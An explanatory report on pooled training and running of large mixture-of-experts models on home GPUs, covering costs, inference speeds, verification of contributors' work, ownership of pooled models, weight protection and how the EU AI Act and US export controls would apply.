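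If owners wanted $50 a month on top of their electricity costs, a 100-day run on 9.1 million American cards would cost about $3.2 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for 500,000 H100s at $2 an hour. A pool could still attract people by offering shares in the model or a currency that might rise in value. Noda reports that the price of TAO rose 90% after Covenant-72B was finished, so some contributors may have earned far more than their work would have sold for on the open market. But a currency can fall just as quickly, and contributors who joined for the money would then have little reason to stay.

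Companies are testing whether households will take part. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes start-ups that offer to rent out gaming PCs, mainly to run finished models, and calls their profitability unproven. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) reports that Microsoft has sought a patent on using idle gaming PCs for AI training, possibly with rewards for their owners, but a patent is far from a working service.

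Some American pilot projects offer homeowners up to $2,000 a month to host devices with powerful GPUs that a company installs, according to *Razpršeni domovi namesto podatkovnih centrov* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor. Because the payment is for hosting the company's hardware, it is a poor guide to what a gaming card could earn. The companies gain access to existing power connections at a time when many communities oppose new data centres.

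### A smaller target

A pool would need far fewer cards just to train a good model of its own. Marin, the 535-billion-parameter MoE model described earlier, has 23 billion active parameters and was due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens by December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. To do this in 90 days, a pool would need fewer than 10,000 RTX 4090s at 20% utilisation. Their electricity would cost about $1.6 million at American household prices.

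Finding 10,000 suitable cards is plausible, given that Node0 attracted 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs in about three weeks. Memory and traffic would be bigger obstacles to training a useful model independently at that speed. One copy of Marin's training state would fill 357 cards with 24 GB each, and the cards in each group would have to exchange tokens over home connections in every MoE layer.

Marin avoided these obstacles with donated computing power. Its data-centre GPUs were paid for by the foundation of Lori Huang and her husband, Jensen, who heads Nvidia, the company that sells most of the chips. The donation made a large MoE model possible outside the biggest AI companies, but left the project dependent on that gift. Open Athena publishes the code and training records as the run proceeds.

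## Running mixture-of-experts models on consumer machines

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, demands much less of home machines than training does, and a mixture-of-experts design helps them more. Inference has no backward pass, so the machines store no gradients or optimiser state. The weights never change, so there is nothing to synchronise. A weight that takes up 16 bytes in training needs only 2 bytes, or half a byte after rounding to 4 bits. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up

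671 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 336 GB

This fills 14 cards of 24 GB, compared with 448 cards for the full training state. The model needs a few more cards in use, because it also stores results for every earlier token in a conversation. Rounding also reduces quality somewhat, by an amount that depends on the method. The developers of colibri, a program for running large MoE models at home, found that one older 4-bit format scored about 9 points worse than the one they now recommend.

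A model can read a whole prompt at once because all its tokens are already there, but it writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes a complete forward pass, which must end before the next can begin. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 tokens per second as the minimum that users of a cloud service expect. That leaves 50 milliseconds per pass, and a single message between two homes can take that long.

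### Splitting a model between homes

Suppose every message does take 50 milliseconds. If 14 machines each hold a few consecutive layers, a token passes through all of them, and the last machine sends the result back to the first:

14 hops × 50 ms = 0.7 seconds per token

If the machines hold different experts instead, each of the 58 MoE layers needs one hop to the experts and one hop back:

58 layers × 2 hops × 50 ms = 5.8 seconds per token

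A 500-token answer, about a page of text, would take 6 minutes if the model is split by layers and 48 minutes if it is split by experts. The same answer would take 25 seconds at 20 tokens per second.

Bandwidth hardly matters when the model is generating text, because a 60 Mbps connection uploads the 14 KB for one token in 2 milliseconds. It matters more when the model is reading a long prompt. With a 10,000-token prompt, 143 MB has to go from each machine to the next, which takes 19 seconds at the same speed, although the machines can overlap their uploads by passing the prompt along in portions.

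Using a mixture-of-experts model instead of a dense one does little to speed up a pool that splits the model by layers, because network delays would take up most of the time in either case. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB of weights per second from its own memory, so reading DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights adds only 0.02 seconds per token across all 14 machines. A dense model of the same total size would add about a third of a second.

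Software can generate more than one token per pass by having a small predictor draft the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. With one large model, colibri gets 2.2 to 2.8 tokens per pass under favourable conditions. At 2.5 tokens per pass, the 14 machines would generate 3.6 tokens per second.

Splitting by experts is more practical within one building. If a hop takes 1 millisecond, the 116 hops add only 0.12 seconds per token. Expert Kit, an early framework for this arrangement, separates the experts from the attention blocks and spreads the experts across CPUs and GPUs on an ordinary network.

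Another project, mesh llm, doesn't send tokens between experts. Each machine stores all the shared weights, the most important experts and some of the others, and handles whole conversations alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the 17 billion shared weights would take up 8.5 GB at 4 bits each, which leaves room on a 24 GB card for about 12 of the 256 experts in each layer. The machine would lack most of the experts that the router picked, so its answers would probably be much worse. The method makes more sense for smaller models, where one machine can hold a large share of the experts.

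The best-known early pool for inference was Petals, in which volunteers each held some of a model's layers. In 2022 its developers reported running BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second on consumer GPUs. Petals had its last release in September 2023, according to a comparison by SwarmLLM, a newer project that also splits models by layers. In September 2026 SwarmLLM's developers reported running a 14-billion-parameter model across three machines on two continents. This was a modest test, because such a model takes up 7 GB at 4 bits and can run on one good gaming card. Their published speeds are for single machines, such as 30 tokens per second for a 3-billion-parameter model on a gaming laptop. Contributors earn nothing. The software counts credits, but no credit has ever passed between two machines in exchange for work, so credits don't get contributors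 better service.

JustVugg, the developer who started colibri, is also working on lumabri, which is meant to run very large MoE models on a swarm of peers. It will face the delays calculated above unless those peers are close together or hold whole layers.

### Keeping the experts in main memory or on disk

A single machine can run an MoE model without a network if it has enough memory to hold the experts. They can be stored in main memory, which Wang and colleagues price at about $3 per GB, compared with $30 for the memory in data-centre GPUs. At those prices, 336 GB would cost roughly $1,000 instead of $10,000. Main memory is slower, but an MoE model reads only a small part of its weights for each token.

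Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, describe a widely used program that works this way. The GPU holds the attention blocks and the shared experts, which every token uses. The routed experts stay in main memory, and the computer's ordinary processor does their calculations. It would take longer to copy the chosen experts to the GPU. A token uses 20.4 billion routed weights in DeepSeek-V3, or 10.2 GB at 4 bits. A server with two processors can read 440 GB per second from main memory, while the slot that connects the GPU may carry only 32 GB per second:

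10.2 GB ÷ 440 GB/s ≈ 0.023 seconds

10.2 GB ÷ 32 GB/s ≈ 0.32 seconds

The first figure would allow about 43 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues put the real speed of KTransformers at about 16, partly because the processor and the GPU spend time waiting for each other. Chen and colleagues reduce the waiting by letting the results of some experts arrive one layer late. This made DeepSeek-V3 a third faster and lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.5%.

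Wang and colleagues reached 28 tokens per second with 4-bit weights, and 21.5 with the model's original 8-bit weights, on two server processors with one or two consumer GPUs. Unlike KTransformers, they process prompts by streaming the experts to the GPU. Thousands of prompt tokens share each expert, which makes the copying worthwhile, and one GPU can read a prompt of 32,000 tokens in under 30 seconds. This is as fast as a good cloud service, at least for one user. But the machine is a small server, with far more main memory than a home computer.

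On ordinary computers, colibri keeps the shared weights in main memory and reads the experts from disk as the router picks them. Its main test model is GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model with 744 billion total and about 40 billion active parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, the next version has 75 MoE layers and uses 8 experts per token in each, at 21.2 MB per expert:

75 × 8 × 21.2 MB ≈ 12.7 GB per token

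A fast drive that reads 6.3 GB per second takes 2 seconds to do this, and one that reads 1 GB per second takes 13. The program reads less from the drive by keeping frequently used experts in memory.

The table compares measured speeds with the two calculated ones for pools of homes.

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two server processors, 1–2 consumer GPUs | DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 28 | 18 seconds |
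| Six RTX 5090s, all experts in memory | GLM-5.2 | about 9 | 55 seconds |
| PC with 128 GB of memory | GLM-5.2 | 1.83 | 4.6 minutes |
| 14 homes, split by layers (calculated) | DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 1.4 | 6 minutes |
| 14 homes, split by experts (calculated) | DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 0.17 | 48 minutes |
| PC reading experts at 6.3 GB/s | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 0.11 | 78 minutes |
| Laptop with 25 GB of memory | GLM-5.2 | 0.05–0.1 | 1.4 to 2.8 hours |

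One well-equipped PC can therefore match a pool of 14 gaming cards without depending on 13 other people. Pooling mainly helps people whose own machines would have to read nearly all of the model's weights from a slow disk. Even then, a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering would take hours.

Home machines do much better with smaller MoE models. Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. In colibri's tests it generated 105 tokens per second on a 24 GB workstation card, 30 on a computer with an older 8 GB gaming card, and 14 on a desktop processor with no GPU. A dense Qwen model with 27 billion parameters ran at 3.45 tokens per second on a server's processor. The comparison is rough because the machines differed, but the dense model would be expected to run slower because it uses nine times as many weights per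 token. Some small models fit on very common cards. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss has 21 billion parameters, according to Pan and colleagues, and at 4 bits per parameter it would take up 10.5 GB of an RTX 3060's 12 GB.

### Why data centres run the same model more cheaply

A home machine with one user reads each expert's weights from memory, uses them for a single token, and then has to read the next set. A data centre processes tokens from many users together, so it can read an expert once and use it for every token that needs it. If the router picked experts at random, a batch of B tokens would on average need this many different experts in each of DeepSeek-V3's MoE layers:

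256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^B)

One token uses 8 of the 256 experts. Eight tokens together use about 57, or 7 each, so eight people who share a home server barely reduce the reading per token by combining their requests. A thousand tokens use all 256, or about one expert for every four tokens, so the server reads 31 times less expert data per token than it would for a single user. Chen and colleagues note that large services may combine tens of thousands of requests.

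When eight users share a dense model, they all use the same weights, so the reading per token falls eightfold. An MoE model reads few weights per token for one person and far fewer when thousands share it, but a household or small club gets little of the benefit of sharing. Wang and colleagues increased their machine's total output by 50% by processing two small batches at once, with the CPU working on one while the GPU worked on the other.

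Saving money is not a reason to run large models at home, because generating text there costs more than in a data center. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-H800 servers generated an average of about 14,800 tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $0.30 per million tokens, not counting the machines that process the prompts. At 28 tokens per second, Wang and colleagues' machine would need ten hours to generate a million tokens. If it drew 1 kilowatt, the electricity alone would cost $1.70 at the US household price. The 25 GB laptop would need four to eight months to generate as many.

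### Privacy and checking

Privacy is one such reason, since someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't have to share their prompts with anyone. Chen and colleagues report that KTransformers runs on hundreds of machines whose owners need security or want to examine a model's internals.

A pool loses much of this advantage. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but each machine has to decrypt its input before it can do any calculation. SwarmLLM has an optional mode in which the user's own machine runs the first and last layers, so the other machines receive lists of numbers instead of words. This adds about one round trip per token. The weights are public, so the owner of one of those other machines could still learn a lot by running the earlier layers on likely words and seeing which ones produce the numbers that arrived. A cloud company can also read prompts, but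 its customers know who it is and have a contract with it.

People can solve most of the trust problem by pooling only with people they know, but this gives up the scale that pooling was supposed to provide. SwarmLLM can restrict a user's prompts to a chosen group of devices. In *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, Belshaw and Watson (2026) planned an online session in which participants would split one model between their own computers.

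Users also need to know that the right model is answering them, because a contributor could save work by running a smaller or more heavily rounded one. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used a method called TOPLOC to catch this. While a machine generates text, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's final-layer results every 32 tokens, which slows it by about 1%. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprints. Because the validator has the whole text, it can process all the tokens at once, as with a prompt, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating them. The comparison tolerates small differences between types of GPU but detects rounded weights.

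A cheat could still generate the text with a small model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprints. Validators therefore also check the probability the large model assigned to each token. If another model generated the text, too many tokens will have a probability near zero. To catch machines that cut answers short, validators reject any answer that ends before the length limit unless the model gave the end marker a probability above 10%.

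These checks take much less computation than repeating the work, but someone the users trust has to run the complete model. If a pool served DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, that person would need at least 14 more 24 GB cards, or a server with enough main memory.

### Work that can wait

Slow answers matter much less when a model is writing synthetic data, because nobody is waiting for them. AI developers generate large amounts of this data, such as problems with worked solutions, to train other models. The machines download the weights once and send back only text. Prime Intellect generated synthetic data on a pool of machines in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, which split the model by layers, according to Epoch AI.

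Bulk work also brings back some of the savings from large batches. When 14 machines work on one text, only one of them is busy at any moment. With several hundred texts in progress they could all work at once, until their upload speed of 60 Mbps, or 7.5 MB per second, became the limit:

7.5 MB/s ÷ 14.3 KB per token ≈ 520 tokens per second

Each text would still grow by only about one token per second. The pool would need perhaps 24 cards instead of 14, to leave memory for all the unfinished texts. With RTX 4090s at full power, the electricity would cost about $1 per million tokens at the American household price, which is less than for a single user on a home server but three times the estimate for DeepSeek's data centre.

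Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating text. In each step of the INTELLECT-2 run, contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming, 4,096 answers in all. Software scored the answers and compared each score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the model more likely to produce the above-average answers and less likely to produce the others. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the group is no use for training and the software discards it. Harder problems produce more discarded groups, so Jaghouar and colleagues expect generating answers to take up a growing share of the computation.

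More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI. They generated the answers and ran the software that graded them, while Prime Intellect's trusted machines verified their submissions, updated the weights and distributed new versions. A formula assigned each node its problems based on its address, so that nobody could pick the easy ones.

Sending 62 GB of new weights to all the nodes took 14 minutes on average. The first answers arrived about 10 minutes later, and checking them usually took less than a minute. In a run with short answers, enough verified answers for the next step were ready 22 minutes after the weights had gone out. In a run with longer answers, this took 29 minutes. Meanwhile, the central GPUs spent 21 or 22 minutes training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, so they were rarely idle.

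Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer GPUs can generate the answers, but this run was better suited to larger machines. The weights would fill three 24 GB cards. Downloading them at 200 Mbps would take nearly twice as long as a training step, so a home computer would always be working with an old version. A 4-bit copy would fit on one card and download in 11 minutes, but TOPLOC would flag its answers as coming from an altered model unless the validators used the same copy. Answers from a version four or five steps old might still be useful, which would give slow connections more time. However, Jaghouar and colleagues used a delay of two steps and say that longer delays need more research.

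The model improved only a little on its starting point, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on one mathematics test, from 64.8 to 64.9 on another, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on programming, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning, so large gains were unlikely. The run is good evidence that dispersed machines can supply usable answers, though it does little to show that the result was worth the effort. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

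Gensyn's *RL Swarm* has no central training cluster. Participants train their own models, which learn partly by criticising one another's answers. Gensyn reports that the models learn faster together than alone, but this is the company's account of its own product. Each model must be small enough to train on its participant's hardware.

Generating answers is still probably the best use of dispersed gaming cards in training. If a machine drops out, the run loses only that machine's unfinished answers. A slow card just contributes fewer answers, and checking them takes little compute. None of this is true of pretraining. MoE models could speed up the work, since a model with few active parameters generates text faster on the same card, but INTELLECT-2 was a dense model.

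### Using a model and building one

Consumer hardware can already give people access to models without any pooling. A gaming card can run a small MoE model faster than many people read. A small server, which a university department or a small company could afford, can run DeepSeek-V3 at the speed of a cloud service.

Owners of such machines can also adapt a model. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which saves most of the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state. According to the KTransformers documentation, it can adapt DeepSeek-V3 this way at about 40 tokens per second, with 70 GB of GPU memory spread over several cards. At that speed, a million tokens of specialist text would take about seven hours, while the 14.8 trillion tokens of the original training would take nearly 12,000 years.

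Being able to run a model therefore gives people much more independence as users than as builders. They can keep a model after its developer withdraws it and fine-tune it for a new subject or style. But they depend on a developer to release the weights, and that developer has already chosen the original training data.

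## Who would gain power if pooled training worked

If pooled training worked, groups outside the large companies would no longer have to wait for someone else to release a model. Whether AI would be less concentrated would depend on how much the large companies gained from the same methods and on who made the decisions in a pool.

### The largest companies can use the same methods

Most pooled runs build on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind developed. Epoch AI points out that a method that works over slow links can easily be adapted to a single data centre, while one that needs fast links works only there. Companies can therefore adopt anything useful that pools invent, but only some of companies' methods will work for pools.

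Some companies already train models across several buildings or sites. According to Epoch, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centre buildings. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles apart and one about 50 miles away, would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. NVIDIA tested training over a much longer distance with Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model. With about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart, training ran at over 96% of the speed it reached with the same number in one data centre.

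In November 2026 the company Core Automation reported training an MoE model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters some 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25 Gbps link. That link can send a full 16-bit copy of the weights in about 20 seconds, which would take more than two hours at a typical home upload speed. A round trip through fibre over that distance would take at least about 0.14 seconds, so it would make sense to keep the constant traffic between experts inside each cluster.

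Epoch's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run suggests that a rich company could spread training across distant sites for little extra money. Epoch imagines 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The model has 72 trillion total parameters and 4 trillion active ones. The sites spend about 5 seconds computing each batch, then about 0.22 seconds averaging their gradients. This requires links of 6 petabits per second, 100 million times a typical home upload speed. The network would cost about $410 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, even excluding the chips.

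These sites would synchronise after every step, so they would not lose the quality that pools lose by synchronising rarely and compressing heavily. Low-traffic methods help pools more than they help a company that can afford its own fibre, but mostly by offsetting a disadvantage that such companies never had.

Companies would gain easier access to electricity. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take more than 55 months to process, and power companies are often reluctant to commit so much to one customer. Epoch still expects developers to build single large campuses where they can, because linked sites need more permits and have more points of failure. Companies are still building very large clusters, such as the gigawatt-scale one behind Meta's recent Muse models (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Prometheus*).

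### Who would control a pooled model

Pluralis says on its website that it wants models to be "owned by the collective". According to its *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, the technology would enforce the members' shares without contracts or courts.

Dividing ownership according to the computing power each participant contributes, as Pluralis proposes, favours whoever has the most hardware. Under the assumptions used earlier, an H100 in a data centre does 18 times as much work as an RTX 4090 at home. If a million home cards trained a model together, a company that joined with 56,000 H100s would earn half the ownership. At $2 per GPU-hour, using those H100s for a 100-day run would cost about $270 million, less than 2% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Amazon's New Carlisle site has the computing power of more than 12 times that many H100s.

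Long accepts that larger contributors would have more influence, but argues that power would still be less concentrated than it is now. This is plausible if nobody has a large share of the pool, but that is hard to maintain. If the rules limited each member's share, a company could enter its machines under many names. Giving every person one vote has the same weakness unless the pool checks identities, and then it is no longer permissionless.

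Contributors could also sell their shares, since Long wants the credentials to be transferable. If the shares carried votes, an investor could buy control without contributing any GPUs. Money already brings some power under Gauntlet, where the validator with the largest stake publishes the list of accepted contributors.

In practice, the developers of the software have had the most control. Avraham and colleagues write that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized", though they hope to eventually do without central coordination. Pluralis designed the model and chose the training text. Its admission service, the Authorizer, checked each newcomer's software, assigned the machine to a stage and limited how fast new machines could join. Contributors could decide whether to take part, but not what to train. If Pluralis had divided ownership according to the computing power each party contributed,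 it would probably have kept more than half.

Pluralis could have assembled the whole model, although Avraham and colleagues also state that no single party ever has the full weights. The company ran machines in all seven stages, and its machines regularly saved copies of the stages for newcomers to download. The statement is true of the contributors, whose machines each held one stage.

None of this is surprising in an early experiment, and it may well change. Pluralis has published the code, so contributors who dislike its decisions could start their own run. In ordinary open-source software, the main check on a project's leaders is that others can copy the project and continue it elsewhere. Contributors to a pooled model would have the same check only if they could copy the weights too.

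### Weights that no member can copy

Pluralis wants to make exactly that impossible, so that no data centre can undercut the people who paid for the training.

Splitting a model into stages is not enough to protect it. A participant could save one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and save the next, until the set was complete. Long and colleagues prevent this by changing the weights regularly without changing what the model does. At the boundary between two stages, they multiply the last matrix of one stage, V, by a random matrix T, and the first matrix of the next stage, U, by its inverse:

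V → V T

U → T⁻¹ U

The two changes cancel out, because V T T⁻¹ U = V U. Both machines then delete T.

Suppose each stage multiplies its input by a single number, the first by 6 and the second by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. If T is 2, the stages become 12 and 2.5, which still give 30. If the next T is 4, they become 48 and 0.625. Someone who saved the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second would have 12 and 0.625, which give 7.5 instead of 30. In a real model, T has thousands of rows and columns, and finding the missing correction is much harder.

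Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small language models and found almost no effect on their predictions. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed a running model by about 3%. Repairing a 1-billion-parameter model whose layers came from different times took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. This falls short of Long's 2024 standard that copying should cost more than training anew, but repairing a large model would still be very expensive. All the tests simulated the network on a single machine.

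The protection may weaken as a pool grows. The changes do not stop someone who holds every stage at the same moment, and Long and colleagues calculate that this risk is very low only if each stage has few copies. A pool of small cards would have many. Suppose 100,000 RTX 5090s train a dense model with 671 billion parameters, split into 336 stages with about 300 copies each. Someone who secretly owned 3,000 of the cards would hold about nine copies of an average stage and, if the pool assigned cards at random, would have a 96% chance of holding at least one copy of every stage. Those 3,000 cards would cost about $6 million at list price, while training such a model on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $100 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

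A trusted operator could block this attack by keeping one stage on its own machines, as Pluralis did with the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B. But then nobody could use the model without that operator's cooperation, and pooling was supposed to end that kind of dependence.

Even if the method works perfectly, it conflicts with open release. Users of an open-weight model can keep a copy, run it privately, adapt it and study its internals. If nobody can copy the model, users can do only what the network allows. Long says that a public recipe makes a model easier to audit than published weights do. Researchers could learn things from a recipe that most open-weight releases leave out, such as what text the model was trained on. But the recipe would not reveal a backdoor that a contributor had secretly planted, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents anyone from inspecting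 the weights, so outsiders could only test the model's answers.

A pool that relied on volunteers, donations or public money could instead publish its weights, because it would not need to earn back the cost of training. If Long is right that only payment can attract enough hardware, though, such a pool would probably be much smaller, and advocates would have to choose between scale and open weights.

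### What would stay concentrated

Pooling would spread ownership of the machines used for training, but their chips would still come from a few suppliers, above all Nvidia. Companies also need computing power for much more than the final training run.

A good design takes many experiments. Before training its 535-billion-parameter model, Open Athena trained a model with 5 billion active parameters on 326 billion tokens to test a method for balancing the load between experts, Wojdyla reports. By the 6-FLOP rule, this one test took about 10²² FLOP, a third as much as the whole Pluralis-8B run. Pools could help with smaller experiments, since one gaming card can train a model of up to about 2 billion parameters and thousands of cards could try different ideas at once. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones.

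People who can design such experiments are scarce too. In 2025 Long said that everyone on Pluralis' staff had a PhD in machine learning. Others can get some of this expertise through published software. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a free system from the Allen Institute for AI for training MoE models with up to trillions of parameters. Wiggers also notes that the cost of computing keeps many academics and small laboratories from developing advanced models, and free software does not change that.

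Data is unevenly distributed as well. Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. A pool can use such collections, but not a company's recorded conversations with its users or the text it licenses from publishers. Kryś and colleagues suggest that some owners of private data might trust a pool more than a company, but it would be hard to keep that data private while strangers train on it.

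A finished model also needs computers to run it and a way to reach users. Petals, the volunteer network for inference, reached about 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a 500-token answer took almost a minute and a half. Long himself doubts that cheaper models would spread power. He compares AI with kerosene, whose price fell from 26 to 5 cents per gallon over the 30 years in which Standard Oil became a monopoly. The company controlled distribution through deals with the railways. If all models become about equally good, he expects people to use whichever one is already built into their software, much of which is made by the large technology companies. A pooled model that was only as good as its competitors would face the same disadvantage.

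### Open weights and public supercomputers

Open-weight releases already give people good access to capable models, one of the three aims set out earlier. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, while Covenant-72B performed about as well as models from 2023. Anyone who wants a capable model outside a company's control is therefore better off with an open-weight release than with anything a pool has trained. Open-weight releases do little for the other two aims, because the developer still makes the main decisions.

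Public computing can serve the second aim, training a model from scratch for one's own purposes. The EUROPA consortium, made up of the AI company Domyn and two German research institutes, won a European competition to build an open MoE model with at least 400 billion parameters and support for all 24 official EU languages. The consortium uses JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of projects share. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports tests with a model that has 952 billion total parameters and 33 billion active ones.

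One copy of this model occupies 384 GPUs, each with 96 GB of memory. At first each GPU processed only 90 tokens per second. The engineers raised this to about 1,300, partly by moving stored activations to the memory of the ordinary processors and by removing most of the optimiser's traffic. At the final speed, one copy would process

384 × 1,300 ≈ 500,000 tokens per second

and would need about 11 months to read as much text as DeepSeek-V3 did. At the original speed it would have taken more than 13 years. Four copies could finish in about three months if synchronising them cost no time. The complete run would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times as much as Covenant-72B.

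Simpson reports speeds, not a finished model, so this is evidence that JUPITER can do the work but not that the result will be good. Still, JUPITER is much closer than home machines to producing a large, independently trained MoE model. It uses Nvidia chips, so it does not reduce dependence on chip suppliers. Public officials decide who may use it, and voters have at least some influence over those officials. A group the officials turned down would still need another source of computing power.

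Neither remedy achieves the third aim, a real share in decisions about the most capable models. EUROPA's run would be about 1/170 the estimated size of Grok 4's. A government could build something larger, but would have to spend tens of billions of dollars, as the companies do.

### Whether a weaker competitor would help

Advocates can reply that a pool offering a credible alternative could restrain the large companies even if its models were somewhat worse, because users could switch to it if prices or conditions became intolerable. Long comes close to this argument when he says pools would challenge the emerging oligopoly and guarantee access to base models.

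A pool's effect on prices depends on what it costs to run. By the estimates given earlier, generating a million tokens costs about $0.30 in DeepSeek's data centre and about $1 in electricity alone in a pool of home machines. If both offered the same model, DeepSeek could charge up to three times its costs before the pool became cheaper. It could charge more if the pool's model were worse.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Long's view that users move to the best model and the winner takes most of the market. If he is right, a pool whose models trail those of the leading companies would restrain them very little. The pool would matter most to people whom the companies refuse to serve, or who need something the companies do not make, such as a model for a language with few speakers.

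Open-weight models already provide this kind of restraint, and they are much closer to the frontier than a pool's models would be. A pool would add most if companies stopped releasing open models, which Brukhman expects. Existing ones would then slowly fall behind, and being able to train a new one without any company's help would be valuable even at a higher cost. This is a better argument for pooling than the hope of overtaking the largest companies, but it applies mainly to pools that publish their weights. If a pool kept its weights hidden, users who had lost their open models would again depend on a single service, although one with many owners.

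## What pooled training would do to regulation

Many proposals regulate AI through computing power because large clusters are hard to hide, few organisations own them, and officials can count the chips. Developers can also estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, and so before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but use it because it combines a model's size and its amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. Pooled training could undermine this approach if it produced powerful models without a large cluster or a company in charge.

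### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for models above and below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious damage across the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the weights and the hardware. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

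Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one.

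American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, but until November 2026 they largely did not cover remote use of those chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided to exempt computing capacity provided through "grid or cloud computing", according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Grid computing joins scattered computers into one system, much as a pool does.

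A rule that took effect on November 19 narrows the exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a large amount at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. For a B200 this is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres that share work as a unified whole count together. The rule also abolished an export category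 for model weights that the previous administration had created, which leaves the controls focused on chips and access to them.

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities or the inputs used to develop them grow. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

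Some American proposals identify developers by size instead of measuring training runs. An earlier House draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, ArcaMax reported. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, also varied duties by developer size, and one of its sponsors said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A pool might have no revenue, so a rule of this kind might not cover it, however much computing power it used.

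### Which controls would weaken

Kryś and colleagues make the most careful case that pooled training matters for regulation. They distinguish distributed training by one organisation from decentralised training by a community. A company that spreads a run over ten sites gives inspectors more places to visit, but it still has to answer for the model. Decentralised training is harder to regulate because there may be nobody to answer for a model that a community trains.

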